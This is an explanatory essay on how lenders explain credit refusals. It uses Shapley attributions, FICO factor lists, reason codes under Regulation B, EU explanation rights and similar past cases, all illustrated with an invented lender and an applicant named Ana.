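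Even the size of an interaction depends on the baseline. Compared with an applicant who has no risk features, P1's refusal is due entirely to the interaction. Suppose instead that the baseline group contains the four combinations of credit use and history in equal numbers, with no other risk features. A quarter of the group is refused, each of P1's two features alone adds 0.25, and the interaction adds only the remaining 0.25. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) write a single function of two yes-or-no features in four ways, with an interaction table that looks like "both", "either" or "exactly one", and adjust the single-feature effects to match. All four versions make identical predictions, but a reader would think they describe different ways for the features to work together.

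### Features that go together

The definition of v(S) above gives the interventional version of the Shapley value, which fills in the missing features from the whole baseline group. The conditional version, also called observational, fills them in only from people who share the applicant's values on the features in S. The two versions agree when features are independent but can differ a lot otherwise.

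The two versions treat renting differently. Before P8 arrives, the two past applicants who rent, P1 and P4, are also the only two with a short history. Suppose the lender lists renting among the features when it explains P1's score. The interventional version gives his short history 1.43 points and his renting none, because changing the answer about renting never changes the score. The conditional version gives each 0.59 points, because learning that he rents is as informative as learning that his history is short. If the lender leaves renting off the list, the conditional version gives his short history 1.17 points, so its credit for a feature the model uses depends on whether the lender also lists a feature the model doesn't use.

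Hugh Chen (not the Chen of the FICO entry), Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health records in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance, and the other features correspondingly less. The researchers point out that this can help someone check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its builders removed.

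They conclude that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the world, and they test both uses. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But that ranking was bound to do at least as well as any other, because in a linear model the interventional value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds of default fall when the feature moves to its average. The features also included age, which applicants cannot change.

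Conditional values did better in their other test. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had left out but that were correlated with the ones it used. That helps a biologist looking for genes to study, but a refused applicant is asking about the lender's calculation, and giving credit to renting would misinform her.

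Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take a firmer position and argue that the interventional version is the right way to drop a feature in general. The main objection is that this version tests the model on people who may not exist, such as an applicant with a short history who doesn't rent. This is harmless with a points table, because we can look up the score of any combination. But a black box may give erratic outputs for combinations absent from its training data, and the averages will include those outputs.

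*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version that accounts for how changing one feature would affect the others, which requires knowing what causes what. If missed payments led people to apply for more credit, for instance, part of the effect of the resulting inquiries would be attributed to the missed payments. Where two features only share a common cause, the result is the same as in the interventional version. The causal version may be closer to what people mean by a reason, but lenders rarely have an agreed causal diagram of their applicants.

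When two features match perfectly, no amount of past data can separate their effects. The attribution in that case is an arbitrary choice, according to Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. In one of their tests, the formula used two features that were always equal, and their method attributed the whole effect to whichever came first in the list. Ana's lender can avoid the problem by reading its own table, which has an entry for history but none for renting.

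### The factor list of the two-layer model

To list the important features, Chen and colleagues' FICO entry first picks the two subscales with the largest weighted outputs αₖrₖ. It then picks the two conditions within each subscale that earned the person the most points.

Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a case called "Demo 1", whose predicted risk of default is 95.2 per cent. The leading subscales are Delinquency, with 1.973 points, and Trade Open Time, with 1.947. The list reads:

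1. the worst delinquency in the public record over the last 12 months has a code of 6 or less;
2. at most 95 per cent of accounts have never been delinquent;
3. the average account is at most 48 months old;
4. the average account is at most 69 months old.

Unlike most post-hoc explanations, this list comes entirely from the model's own calculation, but it has several weaknesses as a ranking.

The procedure measures each subscale from an output of zero, meaning no risk, which the sigmoid never reaches, rather than from the average applicant's output. A subscale with a large weight can therefore rank high for nearly everyone, including people who are average on it. In Demo 1 the gap between the two leaders is only 0.026 points. If the average applicant's weighted output were more than 0.026 higher for Delinquency than for Trade Open Time, measuring from the average would reverse their order.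 The points are contributions to the log-odds, not shares of the final risk. A risk of 95.2 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about 2.99, but the two leading subscales add up to 3.92. Since the other eight cannot contribute negative points, the model's constant must be −0.93 or lower.

Items 3 and 4 concern the same feature. Anyone whose accounts average at most 48 months also meets the 69-month condition, so the applicant learns nothing new from item 4, which takes the place of an item that might have been informative. Splitting a feature into thresholds can also push it down the ranking. The four thresholds of External Risk Estimate are worth 2.893 points together, but none is worth more than 0.782. If another feature in the same subscale had a single threshold worth 0.8, the procedure would rank that feature first. Adding up each feature's points before ranking would solve both problems.

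The sigmoid is harder to handle because it makes the features within a subscale interact. Suppose two conditions are worth 2 points and 1 point, and the subscale's risk would be 50 per cent without them. If we add the larger first, it raises the risk by 38 percentage points and the smaller then adds 7. If we add the smaller first, it adds 23 and the larger then adds 22. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 30 for the larger and 15 for the smaller.

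The ranking within one subscale is still correct, because the sigmoid always rises with the subscale's point total, so the condition worth more points also has the larger effect from any common starting point. Comparisons between subscales can be wrong, however. If the subscale just described has a weight of 2, its weighted output is 1.91. Another subscale with the same weight might contain a single 1-point condition that raises its risk from 50 to 73 per cent, for a weighted output of 1.46. If only the first of these subscales makes the top two, the list shows its two conditions and omits the other subscale's condition. But removing the omitted condition would lower the sum of the weighted outputs by 0.46, while removing either of the listed ones would lower it by only 0.44 or 0.14. This happens because the procedure selects factors from the subscales with high outputs, where the sigmoid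 is often flattest and a single factor has the least effect.

A better list would take little computation. The subscales add on the log-odds scale, so a feature interacts only with the others in its own subscale, at most three. Exact interventional Shapley values therefore need at most 2⁴ = 16 sets of features per subscale, instead of 2²³, or about 8.4 million, for all the features together. The single-layer model, which was almost as accurate, would need even less computation, since its contributions are exact after one subtraction. The subscales are still somewhat useful for this purpose, because several related features can matter jointly when none stands out. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) extends importance scores from single features to groups for a similar reason.

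### Additive models with pairs of features

Many current additive models allow some interaction on purpose. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a well-known example. It builds a curve for each feature out of many small decision trees, and adds tables for selected pairs:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that the curves are the interventional Shapley values when the model has no pair tables. If pair tables are included, one has to decide which effects belong to the pair and which to its individual features.

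EBMs settle this with a procedure that Lengerich and colleagues call purification. It subtracts the average of each row and column from a pair table and adds it to the corresponding feature's curve, repeating this until every row and column averages zero. The predictions never change, but the interpretation can change a lot. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified table for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this oddity, which Lengerich and colleagues traced to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas.

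The averages need weights, however, so one must again choose a baseline. One can weight all cells of a table equally or by the number of people in each. Lengerich and colleagues report that in a model that imitated COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions, this choice changed the size of the single-feature effects and occasionally their sign. They consider the true distribution of the data the right weighting, but one has to estimate it.

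Once the terms are pure, adding half of each pair effect to a feature's own effect gives a single number for that feature. This is the ordinary Shapley value if the features are independent, but if they are correlated, it is a related quantity that may not match the interventional Shapley value. A lender could also leave the pairs whole and tell the applicant that a combination of features raised her score. This makes the list longer but avoids splitting effects that are joint in the model.

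*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) establishes when such attributions can be calculated exactly for additive models without pairs, assuming independent features. If each feature can take only a limited set of values, calculating the Shapley values of the score takes time proportional to the size of the model. For the yes-or-no decision, the same task is #P-complete, which puts it in a class of counting problems with no known fast method. The cut-off is responsible, as it was for Ana, because the calculation must count how many combinations of features fall on each side of it. If the points are small whole numbers, the task is feasible again, since a program can track how many combinations reach each total instead of listing them all. A lender with a short points table can therefore explain either its scores or its decisions exactly.

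Bassan and colleagues leave interactions to future work, but other papers cover some models with pairwise interactions. *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023) derives exact interventional values for a linear regression with every two-way interaction, in time proportional to the number of features. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) computes exact values in quadratic time for a family of additive models whose predictions come with uncertainty estimates, and carries that uncertainty over to the attributions.

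Ferrere and colleagues go further and decompose any black box whose features are categories, using only its predictions. Their results show how much a list of separate features can leave out. On a dataset of mushrooms with 22 features, single-feature effects reproduced the model's output almost perfectly. They accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation in output for a model trained on the game Connect-4, 36 per cent for one trained on Dota 2, and 0.3 per cent for poker hands. The poker result makes sense, because a single card gives almost no information about a hand. Shapley values for the cards would still add up correctly, but they would consist almost entirely of interaction effects divided among the cards.

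Credit data are probably closer to the mushrooms than to poker, since additive models predict default well. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) tested four families of models and found that single features and pairs together reproduced more than 80 per cent of the variation in the predictions on every dataset. That figure is an average over many people, so the remainder could be spread thinly over everyone or concentrated in a few applicants, whose lists of important features would then be badly wrong.

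## The reasons stated in a refusal notice

A lender that knows every contribution to a score still has to choose which few to tell the applicant about. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs that choice. Its section on refusals appears in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation.

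A lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The written notice must either give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and it is not enough to say that she failed the lender's internal standards or missed a qualifying score. For example, the invented lender could truthfully tell Ana that she scored 6 points and that it refuses everyone with 4 or more. That statement is consistent with the model and all past cases, but giving it as the only reason would break the rule.

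Congress wanted applicants to learn more useful reasons for a refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* reproduces a passage from the legislative history that gives examples such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of job.

### Which factors a lender may name

The official commentary in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the stated reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of her car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

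This requires faithfulness only in a narrow sense. "You rent" fails because renting earns no points. An attribution method that credits renting because it correlates with a short history would fail too. "High credit use" passes despite the counterexample of P3, because Regulation B does not require global consistency. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. Under the commentary, "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence", so Ana's notice could read "length of credit history, credit use, recent inquiries". She would know which features mattered, but not in which direction, by how much or compared with whom.

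Some lenders decide in stages, and their reasons must come from the stage that produced the refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the notice must give the factors the officer reviewed, even if the scoring system used some of them too. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

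The FICO entry's two-layer model relies heavily on a score bought from outside, the External Risk Estimate. A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of inquiries is one of them). The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, so an applicant can receive one list explaining the decision and another explaining the score.

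### Selecting Ana's reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with one of two baselines, either the average among people who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score or the average among all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest below the baseline become the reasons.

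The invented lender's score counts risk, so an applicant who barely passes has a score of 3. Of the seven past applicants, P3 and P5 have that score. P3 has high credit use, and P5 has a recent delinquency and many inquiries. Ana's excess over each average is as follows.

| Feature | Ana's points | Average of P3 and P5 | Excess over P3 and P5 | Excess over all of P1–P7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High credit use | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.29 |
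| Short credit history | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Recent delinquency | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.86 |
| Many inquiries | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Short history ranks first under both comparisons, followed by credit use and then inquiries. The two methods also give the same order of reasons for every refused person in the past record. The orders could differ at a larger lender, because the group of all applicants includes the people it refused. A weakness common among those people looks more ordinary in that group than among borderline approvals.

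The borderline comparison depends on who is in the group. Once P8 joins P3 and P5 with 3 points, Ana's excess is 2 for credit use and 1.33 for history, and credit use becomes her first reason. If the lender instead widened "slightly above" to include P7, who has no risk points, the two features would tie. A real lender has far more than two borderline cases, but it still has to decide how wide the band is. Under the commentary, lenders may calculate the averages while developing or using the system, so they can settle them in advance.

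Ana's first reason is also a poor guide to what she should do. If only her credit history changed, from short to long, she would have 4 points and the lender would refuse her again. If only her credit use changed, to ordinary, she would have 3 points and get the loan. The comparison with P3 and P5 measures how unusual she is beside people who barely passed, but doesn't test whether removing a factor would reverse the decision. This does little harm if the notice lists both features, but if it gave only the top reason, Ana could wait years for a longer history and still be refused.

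The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two comparisons. Ranking Ana's raw points gives the same three reasons in a different order, with credit use first. Regulation B doesn't prescribe an order, so this method would probably qualify as long as the lender states all three.

### Reason codes

Lenders usually choose these reasons from a numbered list of standard phrases, called reason codes, such as "level of delinquency on accounts". *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software company Intuit uses these codes. About 100 codes are in common use. Intuit's team links each code to a group of related model features, with no feature under more than one code, and records whether a high value of each feature raises or lowers the risk.

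Grouping keeps two thresholds on the same feature from taking up two places, as they did in the FICO entry's factor list. It also makes a model with hundreds of features easier to explain, since an applicant doesn't have to read about five separate measures of her bank balance.

Grouping features can hide the one that mattered. Suppose the invented lender put credit use and delinquency under one code, "use and repayment of existing credit", and summed their excess points. Ana's 1.5 for high credit use and −1 for her clean payment record would add up to 0.5, the same as her inquiries and well below her history. Her clean record would therefore pull the code into a tie for last place, even though it contains the only feature that could have reversed her refusal by itself.

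Intuit avoids this cancelling by finding the single feature with the largest contribution and reporting the code it belongs to. But this can pass over several moderate problems of the same kind. If three related features contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 1.2, the method would still report the code for a lone feature that contributes 0.5. Which method is better depends on whether the applicant would recognise the group as one problem.

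A group can also be too broad to be a specific reason. Traditional FICO scores draw on five categories, according to Chen and colleagues, and the two largest are payment history (35 per cent) and amounts owed (30 per cent). An applicant given "payment history" as a reason would not know which payment to look into. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes an appendix to Regulation B on this point. If a lender's standard form lacks the true reason, the lender may not tick the nearest item and should add the true reason instead.

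### True reasons that seem to conflict

Even specific and accurate reasons can confuse the person who receives them. Chen and colleagues describe a customer who received two credit-score notices, one listing her low credit usage as a strength and the other listing a "thin file" with too few accounts as a weakness.

But the two notices don't have to conflict. An additive model could have separate terms for the share of available credit in use and the number of accounts. Suppose the customer owes $2,500 on three cards with a combined limit of $10,000. If she opened a fourth card with a $2,500 limit and left it unused, she would have one more account and her usage would fall from 25 to 20 per cent. The advice is contradictory only if she assumes that opening an account means borrowing more.

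A readable points table could produce the same pair of notices, so the secrecy of the score is not the whole explanation. Each notice describes one feature with the others held fixed, but one action by the customer can change several. The new card would also add an inquiry and lower the average age of her accounts. She could add up these effects if she had the table, but the notices leave her to guess.

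Ana could face the same puzzle. If the lender measures credit use as a share of her limits, a new card might lower it, but applying for the card would add an inquiry. Under the points table, another inquiry would add nothing because she already has the 1 point for many inquiries, while getting out of the high-use category would remove 3 points.

### Two explanation methods at one lender

Wang and colleagues compared the reasons that two systems would give for the same loans. Their data came from QuickBooks Capital, Intuit's lending business, which had issued tens of thousands of small-business loans, averaging $19,000, since 2017. Applicants supplied about six months of bank transactions, from which the team derived features such as patterns in the account balance. The team counted a loan as bad if the borrower was at least 60 days late or had not repaid in full. They left out loans in good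 standing with more than 30 days remaining.

One system was a scorecard, a longer version of the invented lender's points table. The other was XGBoost, constrained so that predicted risk never changed direction as any one feature rose. The team trained both on 75 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest using the K-S statistic. This is the largest gap, across all cut-offs, between the share of bad loans and the share of good loans that the model would reject. XGBoost scored 0.437 and the scorecard 0.410, ahead of a random forest (0.390) and a neural network (0.385).

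Much of XGBoost's lead over the scorecard may come from the constraint. In a separate cross-validation, the constraint improved XGBoost's K-S by 8 per cent on average, about as much as the lead itself.

For the scorecard, the reason was the feature range that added most to the applicant's risk score. For XGBoost, the team calculated SHAP values, the estimates of Shapley values from the previous section, and selected the feature with the largest value. It then converted each selected feature into a reason code. The two systems gave the same code for about 52 per cent of the riskiest tenth of loans. Agreement fell with the risk score, to 42 per cent in the safest tenth. The figure for the riskiest loans matters more because those are the applicants a lender would refuse.

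Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement reasonable and suspect that the systems differ mainly when no single reason dominates. The higher agreement among risky borrowers fits that explanation, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the two systems differ both in the model and in how they assign contributions. The way contributions are assigned can be enough to change the main reason, since Ana's leading feature changes with the baseline while the model stays the same. Applying SHAP to the scorecard as well would have separated the two causes.

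The study also compares only the top code. If the two systems often listed the same four reasons in a different order, an applicant would hardly notice. Where the reasons differ, both notices could still be lawful, since each has to describe the model that made the decision. The 52 per cent figure is therefore not the share of XGBoost's reasons that are correct.

The team also found a case where an explanation could match the model but give an absurd reason for refusal. One important feature was missing for 84.7 per cent of loans, and the data recorded the missing values as zero. Among the loans with a real value, higher values meant lower risk, but with so many artificial zeros, a constrained model can learn the opposite. SHAP values will then show a healthy figure as a reason for refusal. Wang and colleagues call such explanations incorrect, although the error would be in the model. They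 correct it by giving missing values a separate feature. Intuit has used the XGBoost system for loan applications since July 2019.

### The American rules after the guidance was withdrawn

In Circular 2022-03, the bureau applied the duty to black-box models. A lender could not use a complex algorithm if that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own model was no defence. A note added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking reasons on a sample form was enough only if those reasons were specific and were the principal reasons for the refusal.

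The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Its reasons were general: it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, and it is cutting back its own enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not dispute any of the documents' conclusions in the notice.

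The CFPB's 2026 overview, *Regulations and policy*, lists the withdrawal but no replacement for either circular. Liput's (2026) trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same content as the old Circular 2022-03. The overview does not confirm this, and the number may be a mistake.

The duty to give reasons comes from the Act, the regulation and the commentary, so it never depended on the circulars. The bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not refusal notices.

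A lender that uses a black-box model must therefore still name factors that the model scored, but the bureau no longer explains how to check a post-hoc method. Interventional Shapley values pass the simplest test, since they give no credit to a feature the model doesn't use, such as renting. It is harder to show that they identify the principal reasons, because the commentary assumes that an applicant has a separate score for each factor, which isn't true when features interact.

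### The European rules

In European law, the question falls under data protection. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person in her position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

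The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. The invented lender could tell Ana that ordinary credit use would have got her the loan and that a longer history alone would not. This information is probably more useful to her than a list of factors, but an American notice need not include it. Even the owner of a black box can produce it, by running the model again with altered data. The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to the procedure, but the ruling does not require it to hold for every past case.

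Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by decisions made using high-risk AI systems, which generally include systems that assess creditworthiness. They can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A short list of principal factors, with a statement of whether a human reviewed the score, would seem to meet this requirement. The article sets no explicit test of whether the explanation agrees with the model, but an explanation that misreported the main elements could hardly count as meaningful. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little to the Court's ruling for fully automated refusals.

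It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts to apply. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the postponement covers only Chapter III, the right has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that its system does not count as high-risk, and the right does not apply, until December 2027.

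## Explaining by similar past cases

A list of principal reasons shows Ana which factors counted, but she needs to see past cases to know whether the lender treated similar applicants the same way. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) likens this kind of explanation to legal precedent, where a court follows a past decision unless the new case differs significantly. Lawyers cite similar cases with the outcome they want as well as ones with a different outcome. A lender that shows Ana past cases has to decide which differences are significant and whether to include people it approved.

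### Retrieval in the FICO entry

Chen and colleagues' method takes the past cases that satisfy the applicant's summary-explanation, ranks them by how many binned features they share with the applicant, and shows the top five. Two values count as the same if they fall in the same bin, so External Risk Estimates of 73 and 75 match because both fall in the 71 to 75 bin, but 75 and 76 do not.

Chen and colleagues describe the ranking both as a count of shared yes-or-no conditions and as a count of features in the same range. These two counts can rank cases differently. For example, estimates of 33 and 85 lie on opposite sides of all four thresholds, so they count as four differing conditions but only one differing feature. Counting conditions therefore gives more weight to features with many thresholds.

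Chen and colleagues published an example, part of which appears below. "Repaid" means the person never fell 90 days behind in the two years the data cover.

| Case | Model's prediction | Outcome | Average account age (months) | External Risk Estimate | Months since last delinquency | Age of oldest account (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | default | unknown | 29 | 61 | 7 | 49 |
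| 1049 | default | defaulted | 29 | 61 | 7 | 49 |
| 1479 | default | repaid | 36 | 61 | 11 | 150 |
| 1489 | default | defaulted | 28 | 59 | 9 | 58 |
| 1134 | default | defaulted | 26 | 56 | 10 | 30 |
| 1171 | default | defaulted | 38 | 63 | 15 | 110 |

The predictions all match the applicant's because everyone who satisfies a globally consistent rule has the same prediction. The outcomes can differ from the predictions, as in case 1479, where the model predicted a default but the person repaid. Retrieval ignores outcomes, so the table could show five people who all repaid.

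Five similar cases are too few for a user to validate the model's prediction by hand, although Chen and colleagues say that the cases allow this. Only the cases' outcomes can validate the prediction, and even if the five were a random sample of similar people, four defaults would be compatible with a true default rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The lender already has the data for a much better check, which is to calculate the share of defaulters among everyone who satisfies the rule, often several hundred people.

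Case 1049, the closest match, has the same values as the applicant for every feature visible in the published table, including two omitted from the version above. The demonstration may have reused a record from the dataset as the applicant. If so, the best evidence it offers about the applicant is that person's own record.

The past cases cited in an explanation can contradict the prediction they are meant to explain. Jonathan Dodge gives an example in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (2022). He and his colleagues had explained predictions of reoffending with sentences such as "the training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended". For 16 per cent of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted. Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting. They may still describe the model accurately, and they show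 that the prediction is doubtful, which a person might well want to know.

### How far apart two applicants are

Suppose Ana asks for similar cases after P8 has applied. Three people each differ from her on only one scoring feature, so a simple count of shared features ranks them equally. The lender refused two of them and approved the third.

| Past applicant | Differs from Ana on | Features shared | Distance in points | Decision |
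|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | inquiries | 3 of 4 | 1 | refused |
| P6 | history | 3 of 4 | 2 | refused |
| P8 | credit use | 3 of 4 | 3 | approved |
| P3 | history, inquiries | 2 of 4 | 3 | approved |
| P4 | credit use, delinquency, inquiries | 1 of 4 | 6 | refused |

The distance in points weights each difference by what it is worth in the lender's table:

d(x, y) = Σ wⱼ·|xⱼ − yⱼ|,

where wⱼ is 3 for credit use, 2 for history, 2 for delinquency and 1 for inquiries. This breaks the tie, and it also comes with a guarantee. Two people at distance d have scores that differ by at most d. Ana has 6 points and the highest passing score is 3, so anybody less than 3 points away from her must get a refusal. This holds for people who have never applied as well as for P1 and P6, and it requires no filter.

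The safe distance depends on the person. A lender could call everyone within 2 points of Ana "similar", but the same rule would be wrong for P6, who has only 4 points and is 1 point away from P3, who got the loan. Dodge objects to case-based explanations in general because a distance that doesn't matter far from the cut-off can change the decision near it. With a points table, the lender can calculate how far each applicant is from the cut-off and set the safe distance accordingly.

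A similar approach could work for the FICO entry. In its two-layer model, the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a difference of dₖ points in subscale k changes that subscale's risk by at most dₖ/4. The log-odds of two applicants then differ by at most Σ αₖdₖ/4. This bound usually overstates the difference, because the sigmoid is usually flatter than 1/4, but any past case whose bound is smaller than the applicant's margin must have the same prediction as the applicant.

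Weighting by points also avoids the problem of choosing a baseline. The group average cancels out when we subtract P1's contributions from Ana's, so the distance between them is the same for any comparison group, even though Ana's main reason can change with the group.

Dodge also objects that a model has only some of the relevant facts about a person, so people who look similar on paper may be very different in reality. No weighting can fix this. For example, P1 might have a secure job and Ana none. That difference doesn't help explain why the model refused Ana, because the model had no data on either job, but it matters a great deal if she wants to know whether the lender treated equally creditworthy people equally.

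### Whether to show the people who got the loan

Before P8 applies, filtering the past cases by Ana's rule "short credit history, refuse" removes P6, who shares three of her four features, and keeps P4, who shares only one. The lender then approves P8, who also has a short credit history, and this breaks the rule. If the lender replaces the rule with "high credit use and short credit history, refuse", only P1 is left. P8 can never appear in Ana's table, because a globally consistent rule for her refusal cannot cover anyone the lender approved.

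The filter keeps the displayed cases consistent with the decision, in that none of them contradicts it. But Ana cannot take the table as evidence that the lender treats similar people alike, because it would look the same even if the lender treated them differently.

A cruder filter that discards everyone with the opposite decision could mislead P3, who was approved with 3 points. Four past applicants, P1, P2, P6 and P7, differ from him on a single feature, and the lender refused the first three. With this filter, P3 would see P7 and then people who differ from him on three features. He would not learn that the lender would have refused him if he had one more risk feature of any kind.

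The FICO filter is better than this because it has to find a describable group without exceptions. If a model decides erratically, such groups are small, so low support is a warning sign. The lender should therefore print the support next to the cases, but the support gives no information about people just outside the group.

For Ana, the most informative past applicant is P8, the person just outside. P8 is a counterfactual case, a past applicant much like Ana who got the opposite decision and differs from her only in credit use. P6 is what *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) calls a semi-factual, a case where something changes and the outcome stays the same. P6 has a long history and was refused anyway, so a longer history alone would not have helped Ana.

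P6 also supports a stronger argument, called *a fortiori*. He has only two of Ana's three risk features, and no feature in the table removes points, so if the lender refuses him, it must refuse her. When risk features can never lower the score, this kind of explanation amounts to a proof, just like a sufficient rule. The filter leaves out P6 and shows Ana P4, who provides no such argument because he has a recent delinquency and she does not.

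In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) note that just supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and recommend choosing cases for how useful they are in an explanation. They add that the end user may not see why a case is relevant. A lender could help by marking the features on which each case differs from the applicant's.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) proposes adding the reason. In one example, a bank rejects 57-year-old Cora's request for $14,318. The plain explanation is that the bank would have rejected her even if she had asked for $1,397. The longer version adds "because your Age is 57". This gives information about the model that the plain version omits, but the reason must be complete to be correct. If the lender told Ana "even with a long history we would have refused you, because your credit use is high", the explanation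 would be wrong, because high credit use earns only 3 points. The reason must also include her many inquiries.

Some applicants have no suitable counterfactual case in the record. Before P8, for example, Ana had none that differed only in credit use. Keane and colleagues describe a way to construct one. Their method finds two similar past cases that had opposite outcomes and differ on at most two features, then applies the same difference to the new applicant. This keeps the values realistic, because they all come from real cases. The result still needs checking against the model. For example, the lender refused one of P1 and P3 and approved the other, and they differ only in credit history, but if we give Ana a long history she still has 4 points.

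### Taking the distance from a black box

A black box has no points to use as weights, so researchers have looked for other ways to base similarity on the model. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed using the trained model itself as the distance metric. For a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, they compared patients by the activity in the network's hidden layer, the internal values it calculates to make a prediction. Patients with similar internal values count as similar even if their charts look different. Keane and Kenny (2019) report in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* that Caruana and colleagues gave no detailed results on how well this worked.

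For models made of many decision trees, a common measure of similarity is proximity, the share of trees in which two people reach the same end point. Two people at the same end point get the same vote from that tree, so high proximity limits how far their total votes can differ. If 90 per cent of the trees vote to refuse Ana and someone shares her end point in 70 per cent of them, at least 60 per cent of the trees must also vote to refuse that person.

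However, proximity depends on the order in which the trees split on the features. The invented lender could write its rules as a tree that splits on credit use and then history, which would put Ana at the same end point as P1. Splitting on credit use and then inquiries would put her with P6 instead. Both trees can make the same decisions as the points table for all sixteen combinations of features. So the model's decisions don't necessarily determine which case is most similar, even when the distance comes from the model.

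A twin system pairs a neural network with a separate nearest-neighbour program that uses the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the nearest-neighbour program looks up similar cases using weights taken from the network that reflect how much each feature matters. Keane and Kenny, who coined the term, found only 21 distinct systems in a survey that began with 1,102 search results. The first dated from 1999. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) lists credit ratings among the uses and reports that very few papers had seriously tested which weights are best.

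One early method, called sensitivity, sets a feature to zero for every training case and averages the change in the network's output. For the scores of P1 to P7, it gives credit use a weight of 1.71, delinquency 0.86, history 0.57 and inquiries 0.29. History and delinquency are worth 2 points each, but history gets less weight because fewer past applicants have a short history than a delinquency. These weights are the same for everyone, so they cannot show that a feature matters for some applicants and not for others.

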